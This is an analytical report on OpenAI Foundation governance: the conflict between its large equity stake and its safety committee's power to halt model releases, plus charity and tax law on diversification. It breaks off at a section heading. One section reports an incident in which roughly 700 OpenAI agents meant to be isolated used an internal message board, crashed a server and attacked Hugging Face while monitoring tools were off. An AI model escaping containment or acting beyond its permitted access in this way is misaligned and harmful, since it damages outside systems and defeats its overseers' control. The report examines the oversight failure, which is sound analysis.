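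OpenAI's treatment of its critics has been mixed so far. During its litigation with Elon Musk, it subpoenaed several nonprofits that had opposed the restructuring, seeking internal communications and evidence of ties to Musk. Yet the Foundation gave $450,000 to PICO California, a community organising network in the main coalition of critics. PICO's director told the Chronicle that the grant put no limits on its advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities, and PICO planned to stay in the coalition.

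The Foundation's community grants also partly answer the fear that it would use charity to promote ChatGPT. In October 2026 it announced $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 nonprofits, which can choose any AI tool or none, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). But a local arts group is less likely than a newspaper to discover something that would move OpenAI's share price. OpenAI has become the leading corporate supporter of American journalism, giving newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, urged newsrooms to be clear-eyed about the money, though he does not think they should refuse corporate gifts.

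A donor can reduce the conflict by letting someone else choose the projects. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, to a pooled £27 million fund for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, announced the fund, received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101 of them (UK AISI). The Foundation could pay for tests of OpenAI's models in the same way.

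Testers need access as well as money, and the company controls access. In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. The programme OpenAI announced in November was narrower, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four participating organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The Foundation could press for wider access, but that would make testers more likely to find a costly flaw.

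Researchers who don't want the Foundation's money may find that other funders depend on AI companies too. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares. Future money for independent scrutiny may therefore rise and fall with AI valuations. But Coefficient has no veto over OpenAI's models, so its dependence can affect which research gets funded but not a decision to halt a release.

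## Who holds the safety veto, and how has it been used?

The SSC, whose members are part-time directors, has the power to halt a release. In November 2025 it had four members: Zico Kolter, a machine-learning researcher who chairs it; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026. Kolter and Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board. Unless one of the other three has left, most of the committee's members are dual directors, who also sit on the board of the company whose releases they can halt.

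### From test results to a halted release

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is safe to release. The framework sets risk thresholds, and a group of employees judges whether a model has crossed one and whether its safeguards are good enough. The SSC can overrule them. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, it can demand extra safeguards or halt a release even where the thresholds would permit the release.

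Two documents define the safety veto, and OpenAI has published neither. The nonprofit's board set out the committee's powers in the first, dated September 2024. The second is a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. Attorney General Bonta's office has the right to see the contract and any material change to it, but the public must rely on the memorandum's summary.

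"Safety and security" has no published definition. Not For Private Gain has asked, for example, whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Its earlier statement read the conditions as treating everything SSC members do in that role as a safety and security matter. If that reading is right, the SSC may have some freedom to widen its own remit.

The committee's explicit power to halt applies to releases. Before release, its job is to review how the company develops a model, and it can require measures to reduce the risk. Other checks are weaker at that stage. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower policy to satisfy Californian and European law. California can fine the company up to $1 million for each breach of that policy, but the policy mostly covers models released to outsiders.

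The committee needs to know what is happening inside the laboratory to use its authority there. Kolter may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and he receives all the safety information that the board receives, but this includes only what management has told the directors. A separate and potentially stronger clause lets the Foundation draw on OpenAI Group's employees, research and models free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what the Foundation reasonably needs.

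### What the attorneys general can see

Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet Bonta's staff twice a year, and senior OpenAI Group executives must be available every quarter. The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a cut in its Class N rights or a move out of California. If he hires experts to review such a proposal, the Foundation pays for them. He also gets advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority. The Delaware Department of Justice also gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

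These notices concern changes to the rules. A decision to release a model doesn't trigger one, even if the committee was evenly split, so the attorneys general will learn how the committee used its veto only if they ask or somebody tells them.

The memorandum is enforceable in San Francisco's superior court, and neither side can end it alone. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator and co-author of both Not For Private Gain statements, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025 that holders of at least 2% of OpenAI Group's shares could also sue its directors for putting profit before safety. At the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in November 2026, 2% would be worth $25 billion, and few investors with that much at stake would go to court to slow down a release. The Foundation easily meets the threshold, but it would be suing its own directors.

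One of the conditions requires OpenAI Group to publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will follow. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Keeping that promise would presumably destroy much of the value of the Foundation's stake, which could cost the Foundation far more than any delay. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

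### Does the mission-only rule cover the Foundation's own money?

When OpenAI Group's directors decide a safety or security question, they may consider only the mission. The rule expressly excludes "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Because the Foundation is a stockholder, the rule, read literally, forbids a director to consider its endowment when she decides whether to hold back a model, just as it forbids her to consider Microsoft's profits. Lost grants would then no longer count in the earlier calculation of a three-month delay. Saving just over 5,000 lives would be enough to justify the delay, and the overseer with a 26% stake would wait.

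A director who wanted to count the grants could argue that they are part of the mission, because medical research paid for by AI profits is arguably one of the benefits AGI should bring to humanity. The nonprofit's 2020 certificate of incorporation gives this argument some support, since it allows the charity to back efforts to "safely develop and distribute such technology and its associated benefits". If she is right, the harm needed to justify the delay rises back to about 145,000 lives, and she releases the model.

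Her reading would leave the rule some effect, because she would still have to ignore the losses of Microsoft, employees and other investors, who own about three-quarters of the company. But losses on the remaining quarter, which she could consider, are the ones most likely to sway a conscientious director.

The literal reading is probably better. The clause has no exception for charitable stockholders, and it excludes "any other interest", which would seem to cover a charity's interest in having more to give away. But neither attorney general's document mentions the endowment in this context. Attorney General Jennings said she aimed to keep the mission from being "diluted by the pecuniary interests of the PBC", meaning the company, and did not mention the financial interests of the charity that owns part of it.

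It is also unclear whom the rule binds. The rule is in OpenAI Group's charter and is addressed to that company's board, but the SSC is a committee of the Foundation. The California text applies the rule "in connection with all actions and decisions" of the SSC's members. That could mean that the members themselves must ignore money, or only that the company's directors must ignore it when they deal with the committee's decisions. If the second reading is right, the rule doesn't bind Kolter or Christiano, who are not company directors. They would have only their duties to the charity, which include looking after its assets, so they would be the only committee members free to consider the endowment.

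A breach would be hard to prove on either reading, because the rule governs what directors consider, and a director who worried about the endowment would be unlikely to say so in the minutes.

### Two formal delays

The best evidence of how the committee behaves is Kolter's testimony in Musk v. Altman in May 2026. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee's questions and requests for data had held up a model many other times. He also said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live, reported the same two formal delays.

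Kolter's testimony weakens one early criticism. When the restructuring closed, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The 2023 dismissal of Altman was already a counterexample, though it was soon reversed, and the testimony adds cases in which the company waited.

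The delays are much weaker evidence about the stake, because the public doesn't know when they happened. The SSC has had its powers since September 2024, thirteen months before the restructuring, so one or both delays could date from the period when the nonprofit reportedly held about 2% of the company and had far less to lose. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the reasons for the delays either. If each one held up a minor model for a week, they would be consistent with a committee that delays releases only when doing so costs the company little. If they held up a flagship model for three months after October 2025, they would be good evidence that the stake hasn't captured the committee.

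"Requested" is an odd word to use for a committee that can order a halt. The committee may just be polite, since an overseer that gets its way by asking doesn't need to give orders. Or it may ask only for what the company will readily give.

Taylor, who chairs both boards, also testified. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he answered that research and safety were OpenAI Group's job, and he described the nonprofit as a grantmaker that isn't set up to do research. Not For Private Gain saw a worrying gap between the attorney general conditions and how OpenAI's leaders think of the nonprofit. Taylor's answer may be weak evidence of that gap, because the question was about researchers, but the Foundation's hiring fits his description. It made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, for grantmaking and general operations, and in September it still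 had no chief executive.

Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, David Schizer, testified that OpenAI had departed from customary nonprofit practice in several areas and that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission, according to Piedmont Exedra. He was assuming facts that Musk's lawyer hoped to prove, so his opinion depends on whether those facts are true.

### The Hugging Face attack

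The committee's hardest known test, the attack on Hugging Face, did not involve a release. The immediate consequences were limited, but Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, noted that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm. Not For Private Gain assembled the sequence of events from OpenAI's reports and press coverage:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
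|---|---|
| 12 May | AI agents that OpenAI meant to isolate start using an internal message board. A team notices that month but misses the significance. |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to an evaluation, but advise that stopping it "was not required". |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then patches. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations. |
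| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible. |

About 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind it, and the tools it uses to monitor models' reasoning weren't running on those evaluations.

Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack to say that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. So commercial haste probably contributed to the failure, but management would have had launch dates to meet whether or not a charity owned a quarter of the shares.

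OpenAI's statements about the SSC concern the period after the attack. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI also said it was regularly briefing the committee on its new controls, according to SecurityBrief US. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee, before the attack, about the earlier escapes.

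The committee's part in the review was awkward. Its duties include reviewing OpenAI's safety practices, so it was overseeing an inquiry into a failure that it might have been expected to prevent. Outside scrutiny reduced the problem somewhat. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) explains that two independent research firms published reports on the same day as OpenAI, but it also lists matters that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed.

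In August, OpenAI paused a significant number of training and testing jobs on its new Astra models, which it thought might have critical hacking abilities. By November it was monitoring its models across most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A cautious overseer would want both measures, but it is unclear whether the SSC demanded the pause, approved it or simply heard about it. Not For Private Gain describes the pause as the company's decision.

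The attack has led to inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, including Bonta, who served an investigative subpoena. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that talk of "rogue" agents diverts attention from managers' decisions. Investigators could also usefully examine what the Foundation's directors, one level above the managers, knew and could have required.

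### A new member and a missing report

Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

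*OpenAI Report Card* gives OpenAI little credit for the appointment. The conditions required a second Foundation-only director within a year, and Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline, during an uproar over safety. The critics think it looks like public relations. The deadline explains why OpenAI had to appoint someone, but a company that wanted a compliant director would have been unlikely to pick a man who publicly puts the risk of catastrophe at 15%.

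The stake should also have less influence on someone with Christiano's beliefs. Suppose a delay would lower the chance of a disaster killing half of humanity by 1 in 10,000. That would save about 400,000 lives on average, well above the 145,000 needed in the earlier example even when the lost grants count in full. So choosing directors who think the danger is very large can partly make up for the conflict, at least when they expect a delay to help. But Christiano has one vote on a committee of about five.

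The conditions also require OpenAI Group to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least yearly. Not For Private Gain found none as of early September 2026, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one since. Counting from the restructuring, the first was due by the end of October. OpenAI could use the report to disclose when the committee delayed models, what it knew before the Hugging Face attack and how it reviewed the Astra models, which the company has since released. In October 2025, OpenAI did not answer a related question from the news site CalMatters about how it would protect the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

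### Is the stake to blame?

The stake is only one possible reason for weak oversight. The directors' two sets of duties, their outside businesses, and the committee's lack of staff or information could each produce it too. These explanations differ in whom they affect:

| Possible cause | Foundation directors affected | SSC members affected |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's stake | All 11 | All |
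| Seats on both boards | 9 | Probably 3 of 5 |
| Business ties to OpenAI or its market | 6 | D'Angelo |
| Too few staff | All 11 | All |
| Too little information | All 11 | All, though Kolter can attend the company's board meetings |

The count of business ties comes from Not For Private Gain, which lists Taylor, whose startup is an OpenAI customer; D'Angelo, because Quora's chatbot platform is also a customer; and Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Vélez and Vince, the finance executives who joined in July, run Nubank and the bank BNY, both also OpenAI customers. Altman personally holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. He and D'Angelo both own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months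 after the memorandum. Altman has rejected Musk's accusations of enrichment and testified that he recused himself from key discussions with companies he had invested in, as Dunya News' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* reported.

These ties are good reasons to worry about the full board, especially since OpenAI Group's board decides which of its own directors count as independent. But they don't explain the SSC's conduct well, because only one of the committee's known members is on the list. Recusal can also deal with many of the ties, since they belong to individuals.

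Service on both boards affects more of the committee. In OpenAI's defence, the mission-only rule gives company and Foundation directors the same goal on safety questions, so on paper the two duties conflict least where the veto applies. Dual directors also know the business, which may help them ask better questions. But a director who approved a product plan and its launch date at one meeting may be reluctant to block the product at the next. Managing the conflict also depends on the company, whose compliance officer, with outside lawyers, trains dual directors in their duties to each board. A lawyer for OpenAI's operating company signed the California memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf.

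The shortage of staff is different, because the Foundation could easily end it. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time on overseeing the company. Whitmer warned in 2025 that leaving the job to four volunteer directors would be "a big failure mode". Twenty specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $20 million, about one seven-thousandth of the value of the Foundation's ordinary shares at the end of 2025. The Foundation's board also makes the final decision on what help it can reasonably require from OpenAI Group. So if the committee lacks staff, that is largely because the board hasn't insisted on them. The Foundation's stake in the company could explain why, but so could the dual directors' loyalties or the slow start of a new organisation.

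The committee may also believe that it already has enough help. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but they answer to management, which can reorganise their teams or dismiss them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In October, OpenAI was criticised for dismissing safety staff who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Three former employees published a letter, and OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Whoever is right in these disputes, a committee that relies on the company's employees for warnings can lose those employees through management's decisions.

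The SSC most plausibly failed to prevent the Hugging Face attack because it lacked information. OpenAI didn't know for a week that its models were responsible, so the SSC could hardly have known. The earlier signs are harder to judge, because some employees did know about the message board, the suspicious evaluation and the crashed server. If nobody told the SSC about them, it had no decision for the stake to influence. If it knew and let the evaluations continue, its motives become the main issue. Its minutes from May to July 2026 would show whether it knew, and Bonta could ask for them.

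However, the minutes would not separate the effect of the stake from the effect of dual service. Comparing the committee's conduct before and after October 2025 wouldn't either, because the Foundation acquired its large stake and its directors joined the new company's board in the same restructuring. The 2023 dismissal helps somewhat, because it shows that an overseer can fail under pressure without a large endowment to protect. The nonprofit's board backed down within days, when its reported stake was about 2%.

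Voting records would be more useful. If Kolter and Christiano regularly voted for delays that the dual directors opposed, the directors' second board seat would be a likely reason, although the two men were also chosen for their expertise in AI, which could explain the difference too. Comparing votes cannot isolate the effect of the equity stake, because every committee member serves the same endowment.

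## Why would the Foundation keep its shares, and what does keeping them cost?

The Foundation could keep its endowment from biasing its safety decisions by selling the shares and investing in something else, as the Ford Foundation and the Wellcome Trust did with their shares in the companies that had made them rich. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition is already pressing the Foundation to sell and diversify, but its concern is that the charity could lose money if the AI bubble bursts, not that its safety decisions could be biased.

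OpenAI seems to expect the Foundation to keep its shares. It describes the Foundation as positioned to be "the single largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success", which the Foundation could hardly be if it sold most of its stake.

Tax is a common reason to hold on to a single stock. A founder who paid almost nothing for her shares may owe a quarter or more of the proceeds in tax when she sells. A US charity generally owes little or nothing, so the Foundation needs another reason to keep its shares.

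### Who would buy?

Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) agreed with Taylor that the Foundation is one of the best-resourced charities ever, but only "on paper". Until OpenAI lists its shares, anyone selling them has to find a buyer privately and usually needs the company's cooperation.

Such sales do happen. In August 2026 OpenAI bought about $7 billion of stock from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*, citing Bloomberg. A sale of that size would take less than 4% of the Foundation's stake and pay for seven years of grants at $1 billion a year. Selling half the stake would take more than a dozen such deals. The lack of a public market is therefore a good explanation for why the Foundation hasn't diversified yet, but it would not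 justify selling no shares at all.

OpenAI would also be an awkward buyer, because it spent far more than it took in during 2025 and nine directors would be on both sides of the price negotiation. Outside investors would be better buyers. They put $122 billion into OpenAI in March 2026, and the Foundation could have asked to sell them a few billion dollars of its own shares in that round. This would have been harder by November, when OpenAI had trouble filling a $20 billion round.

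The Foundation may already have sold a small part of its stake. Its grants have far exceeded the cash it held at the start of 2025, and share sales, a loan or a payment from OpenAI Group would each explain the difference. Taylor did not say in his March 2026 update where the $1 billion for grants would come from, and neither the update nor the Foundation's website mentions share sales. Its 2026 tax return should show whether it sold securities. Even if it had sold shares to cover the full $1 billion in approved grants, it would have given up only about half a percent of its stake.

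### Would a large sale scare investors?

A holder who sells a lot of stock at once usually has to accept a lower price, which is a reason for the Foundation to sell slowly. If it sold half of a $275 billion stake at a 5% discount, it would give up about $7 billion.

The harder problem is that investors could read a sudden sale by the Foundation as a warning that a model had failed its tests, because the SSC sees test results that outsiders don't. The price might then fall for everyone, including the Foundation, which would still own the other half.

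Securities law limits this danger, because it forbids the Foundation to sell on the basis of important information that the buyer lacks. The Foundation also has an obvious innocent reason to sell, since it needs cash for grants. Investors would infer even less from sales that followed a published schedule, which is one of the reforms that could separate the Foundation's money from its oversight. If orderly sales by a charity caused a lasting collapse in the share price, the shares were probably overpriced before the sales began.

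Employees and other investors would lose too if the price fell, but the Foundation's directors have no duty to protect other shareholders' gains.

### Waiting for larger grants

Keeping its shares has paid off for the Foundation so far, because the share price has roughly doubled since the restructuring. If the Foundation had sold half its stake for cash at closing, it would now have about $70 billion less on paper.

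That doesn't show that the Foundation should keep holding its shares. The price in a funding round already reflects what investors expect of OpenAI, so the Foundation would need a reason to think those expectations are too low. Investors also don't generally earn a higher return for risk they could avoid by diversifying, so an owner with most of its wealth in one company shouldn't expect to be compensated for the added risk.

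Larger grants later are also worth less if the need is urgent. Suppose the shares grow at a rate r each year, and a dollar of grants becomes less useful at a rate d because some opportunities pass. Waiting a year does more good only if

(1 + r) × (1 − d) > 1.

If grants lose a tenth of their usefulness each year, the shares need to grow by about 11% a year to make up for it. If grants lose a third, the shares need to grow by 50%. A loss of a third is plausible for research on making powerful AI safe, if powerful AI is close. Not For Private Gain cites an interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, and finds the Foundation's slow spending surprising given that expectation. Grants for Alzheimer's research may lose usefulness much more slowly, and could even become more useful if better AI tools make next year's research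 more productive.

Another argument for keeping the shares is that they would be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is also when the Foundation would most need money for AI resilience. Economists call this mission hedging. It is a serious argument for owning AI stocks, but a weak one for owning only OpenAI's. A basket of AI developers and chipmakers would also gain from rapid progress, and it would lose much less if the Foundation halted an OpenAI model. The hedge would also fail after an accident at OpenAI, because the need for safety research would rise while the shares would probably fall.

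### Does the stake protect the Foundation's control?

The stake makes it harder for other shareholders to reach the two-thirds vote that dismisses a company director, a rule that Not For Private Gain traces to Article V of OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation. The effect is easy to calculate. If the Foundation owns a fraction f of the voting shares and votes against a dismissal, its opponents need

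(2/3) / (1 − f)

of all the other shares.

| Foundation's share of the votes | Support needed among other shareholders |
|---|---|
| 26% (at closing) | 90% |
| 22% (estimate for late 2026) | 85% |
| 11% (after selling half) | 75% |
| 5% | 70% |
| None | 67% |

These figures assume that every ordinary share carries one vote and that the two-thirds threshold applies to all shares, including those whose owners don't vote. The second assumption matches Delaware's usual rule for removing directors, which counts the shares entitled to vote. If only votes cast count, shareholders who don't vote don't help the Foundation.

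So selling most of the stake would make a dismissal noticeably easier, but it would still be hard without Microsoft's votes. Microsoft owned about 27% at closing and would now own about 23% if it has neither bought nor sold shares. While the Foundation keeps 22%, shareholders other than Microsoft and the Foundation own only 55%, so they can't reach two-thirds without Microsoft. If the Foundation sold down to 5%, those other shareholders would own 72%, and nearly 93% of their shares would have to vote for dismissal to reach two-thirds without Microsoft.

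Hostile investors would also gain little from dismissing directors. If the nine dual directors make up the whole company board, the yearly limit of one-third would let shareholders dismiss three of them, and the Foundation would choose all three replacements. Investors could repeat this every year without ever seating a director of their own. They might still frighten a director who wanted to keep her seat. But they couldn't remove anyone from the Foundation's board, and the SSC is a committee of that board, so they couldn't take over its power to halt a release.

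The Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from its Class N stock, and the California Attorney General's memorandum does not require it to own a minimum number of ordinary shares to keep that power. The memorandum leaves any decision to give up the Class N stock to the Foundation's board. It does not list a sale of ordinary shares among the events that require 21 days' notice to the attorney general.

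Control may therefore be a reason to keep some shares as a buffer, but it is a poor reason to keep $275 billion worth. The nonprofit's board had full legal control when it reinstated Altman in 2023, so a lack of votes did not cause its defeat.

### Must a charity diversify?

Delaware and California have both adopted the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA), a model law on how charities invest. UPMIFA requires a charity to diversify an investment fund unless it reasonably decides that, because of special circumstances, the fund's purposes are better served without diversification. It also requires a charity that receives property to decide within a reasonable time whether to keep or sell it.

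The Foundation could try to avoid the rule by arguing that its shares are program-related assets, which a charity holds mainly to carry out its purpose and not as an investment. UPMIFA doesn't apply to such assets. The Class N stock fits that description well, since its only function is control. But Taylor described the purpose of the ordinary shares as paying for grants, which is what an investment is for, so they are a poor fit for the exemption.

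If UPMIFA does apply, the directors would have to point to special circumstances to justify keeping the shares. The law lets them consider whether an asset has a special relationship to the charity's purposes, and they could cite control, OpenAI's prospects and the difficulty of selling. The control argument is weak, for the reasons above. The difficulty of selling is a strong argument today, but it only justifies delaying a sale, and it will be much weaker once the shares trade publicly.

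A court is unlikely to find a breach soon. The Foundation has owned the stake for only thirteen months. Under UPMIFA, a court judges directors by what they knew when they decided, so a board that took outside advice and recorded its reasons would be fairly safe even if the stock later crashed. The attorneys general, who are the officials most likely to enforce the duty, approved a deal that paid the charity in stock. California's memorandum neither requires the Foundation to diversify nor sets a date for considering it.

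### Public charity or private foundation?

Despite its name, the Foundation operates as a public charity. This classification affects both its money and its control of OpenAI, because two relevant federal tax limits on private foundations don't apply to public charities.

A private foundation generally has to pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year. The Foundation held $140.2 billion of ordinary shares at the end of 2025, so 5% would be $7 billion, or almost $14 billion at November's valuation. It planned to spend at least $1 billion. Its 2025 grants were about 0.03% of its stake, although Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) called them the largest outside philanthropic commitment OpenAI had made. If the Foundation had to meet the 5% rule with shares that pay no dividends, it would have to sell or give away about a twentieth of its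 stake every year, and after ten years it would have about 60% of its original shares.

The second limit, on excess business holdings, would be more disruptive. A private foundation and its insiders together normally can't own more than 20% of a company's voting stock. The tax rules usually measure voting stock by the power to elect directors, and the Foundation's Class N stock elects all of them, so as a private foundation it would probably count as owning 100% of the votes. Its ordinary shares, which don't elect directors, might be allowed. The rule could force the Foundation to give up control of OpenAI while letting it keep its financial interest, which is the opposite of what a critic of the conflict would want.

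The Foundation therefore has a strong reason to remain a public charity, which usually requires showing broad public support. Under the main test, at least a third of a charity's support over five years must come from the public or from government. Each private donor's gifts count toward that third only up to 2% of the charity's total support. A charity that falls short can still qualify with as little as 10% if other facts show that it is seeking public support.

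Dividends and interest count against a charity in this test because they add to its total support but not its public support. Gains from selling shares don't count. This gives the Foundation a reason to keep a stock that pays no dividends. If it sold $70 billion of shares and reinvested the money at a yield of 2%, it would receive $1.4 billion a year in dividends and interest. With no other income, it would then need about $700 million a year in qualifying public support to pass the one-third test, or about $156 million a year to reach 10%. By comparison, OpenAI raised a total of $137 million from donors in its early years.

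This is a real difficulty, but the Foundation can manage it. If it sold shares and promptly gave the money away, it would earn almost no investment income. It could also put the proceeds into funds that pay small dividends. But a large cash gift from OpenAI Group could hurt its status, because most of a gift from a single donor adds only to total support. The Foundation reports the calculation in a public schedule to its tax return, so outsiders can see how close it comes to the limit.

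### What a crash would do to the grants

Share price falls of 60% or more are not rare among technology companies, including successful ones. Meta's shares lost about three-quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022, and Amazon's lost more than 90% after the dot-com boom. Both recovered, but a charity that had to sell shares while prices were low to pay its grants would have missed part of the recovery.

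Two hypothetical endowments each start with $140 billion and spend 5% of their value a year. One holds only OpenAI stock, and the other has sold half of that stock and bought a broad mix of assets.

| What happens | Annual grants, all in OpenAI | Annual grants, half sold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| OpenAI falls 60%, other assets hold steady | $2.8 billion | $4.9 billion |
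| OpenAI falls 60%, other assets fall 20% | $2.8 billion | $4.2 billion |
| OpenAI doubles, other assets hold steady | $14 billion | $10.5 billion |

The third row may show the most realistic crash, since AI companies make up a large part of the stock market and a collapse at OpenAI would probably hurt the others. Selling half the shares still helps a good deal in that case. After the fall in the second row, the concentrated endowment would have to grow by 150% to get back to $140 billion, while the one that sold half would have to grow by 43%.

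Cutting grants does harm that the table leaves out. A laboratory that has hired scientists for a five-year project can't easily dismiss them for two years and start again. If the concentrated endowment instead kept paying $7 billion a year after the crash, and its shares stayed flat, it would run out of money in eight years, while the other endowment would last fourteen.

Volatility also lowers the typical result, even when the average stays the same, because a stock that loses half its value must double to recover. In a standard model of share prices, the typical growth rate is roughly the average rate minus half the square of the yearly volatility. Suppose a single stock and a broad portfolio both return an average of 10% a year. If the stock's volatility is 40%, its typical growth rate is 8 percentage points below the average, and $140 billion invested in it has a median value of about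 $170 billion after ten years. If the portfolio's volatility is 15%, the reduction is only about one percentage point, and the median is about $340 billion. The averages still match because the single stock has a small chance of an enormous gain. OpenAI's shares might become less volatile as the company matures, which would narrow the gap.

But the Foundation isn't yet spending anything close to 5%. Even after a 60% fall, it would have $56 billion, enough for 56 years of grants at $1 billion a year. So concentrating its wealth in one company poses very little threat to its current grants, and the bigger problem for now is the shares' influence on its safety decisions. If it began spending as much as its wealth allows, both problems would matter.

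Selling half wouldn't remove that influence. In the earlier invented example of a three-month delay, an overseer with 13% of the company would choose the delay only if it saved at least about 75,000 lives, compared with about 145,000 at 26%. The delay would save 50,000, so the overseer would still release the model unless its stake fell to about 8%. The warrant would also maintain some of the pressure however many shares the Foundation sold. Based on the earlier estimates of the warrant's sensitivity to the share price, selling half the ordinary shares at the end of 2025 would have cut the Foundation's total exposure by only about two-fifths.

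### What would a stock-market listing change?

A listing would give the Foundation's shares a public price and many more potential buyers. But banks that manage a listing usually make existing owners sign a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a period, often about six months. If OpenAI lists in 2027, the Foundation might be unable to sell until late that year or 2028. It could sell some shares sooner, in the listing itself, as large owners sometimes do. Its bargaining position is strongest before the listing, because it appoints the directors who will approve the terms.

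After the lock-up, US securities rules would limit the Foundation's sales because it is a controlling owner. In ordinary trading, it could sell up to 1% of the company's shares or an average week's trading volume, whichever is greater, in any three months. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 1% is $12.5 billion, and selling that much every three months would let it sell half its stake in under three years. It could sell faster by registering a larger sale with the regulator. While it owned more than a tenth of the shares, it would probably have to disclose each sale within two business days, so the public would finally know whether it was diversifying.

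The listing needn't weaken the Foundation's legal control. Stock exchanges accept companies whose directors a single owner appoints and excuse them from some rules on independent directors, though the attorney general conditions would still require an independent majority. New investors would dilute the Foundation's stake but not its Class N powers. A public company tends to have many small shareholders who never vote. If a fifth of the other shares went unvoted and the two-thirds rule counted all shares, removing a director against the wishes of a Foundation with 5% would take about 88% of the votes cast by other shareholders.

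The danger is that the Foundation might agree to give up some of its powers. Investors may pay more for a company whose products no charity can halt, and most of the directors who would have to refuse also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain calls on the Foundation to publish any written approval it gives for changes connected with the listing. The SSC's veto is less well protected than the Class N rights, because the California memorandum's 21-day notice period doesn't cover changes to the contract that grants the veto.

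The committee could come under unusual pressure in the months just after the listing. If it halted a flagship model during the lock-up, the Foundation's stake could keep losing value while the Foundation was unable to sell any shares.

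## What happened to foundations that sold their founding company's shares?

Some other charities that started with nearly all their money in one company later sold their shares. The Ford Foundation and the Wellcome Trust sold all the shares they had inherited. In California, state officials made a health insurer give its shares to charity, and within two years a new foundation was selling them in bulk. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation instead kept its Hewlett-Packard shares through the 2000 technology crash and lost most of its assets.

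These charities' experience can show whether a charity can sell a huge holding, how much it loses on the price, and whether it becomes more independent. But none of them had to judge a product's safety or keep a dangerous one off the market, so their experience can't show that selling makes a charity a better judge of safety.

### The Ford Foundation

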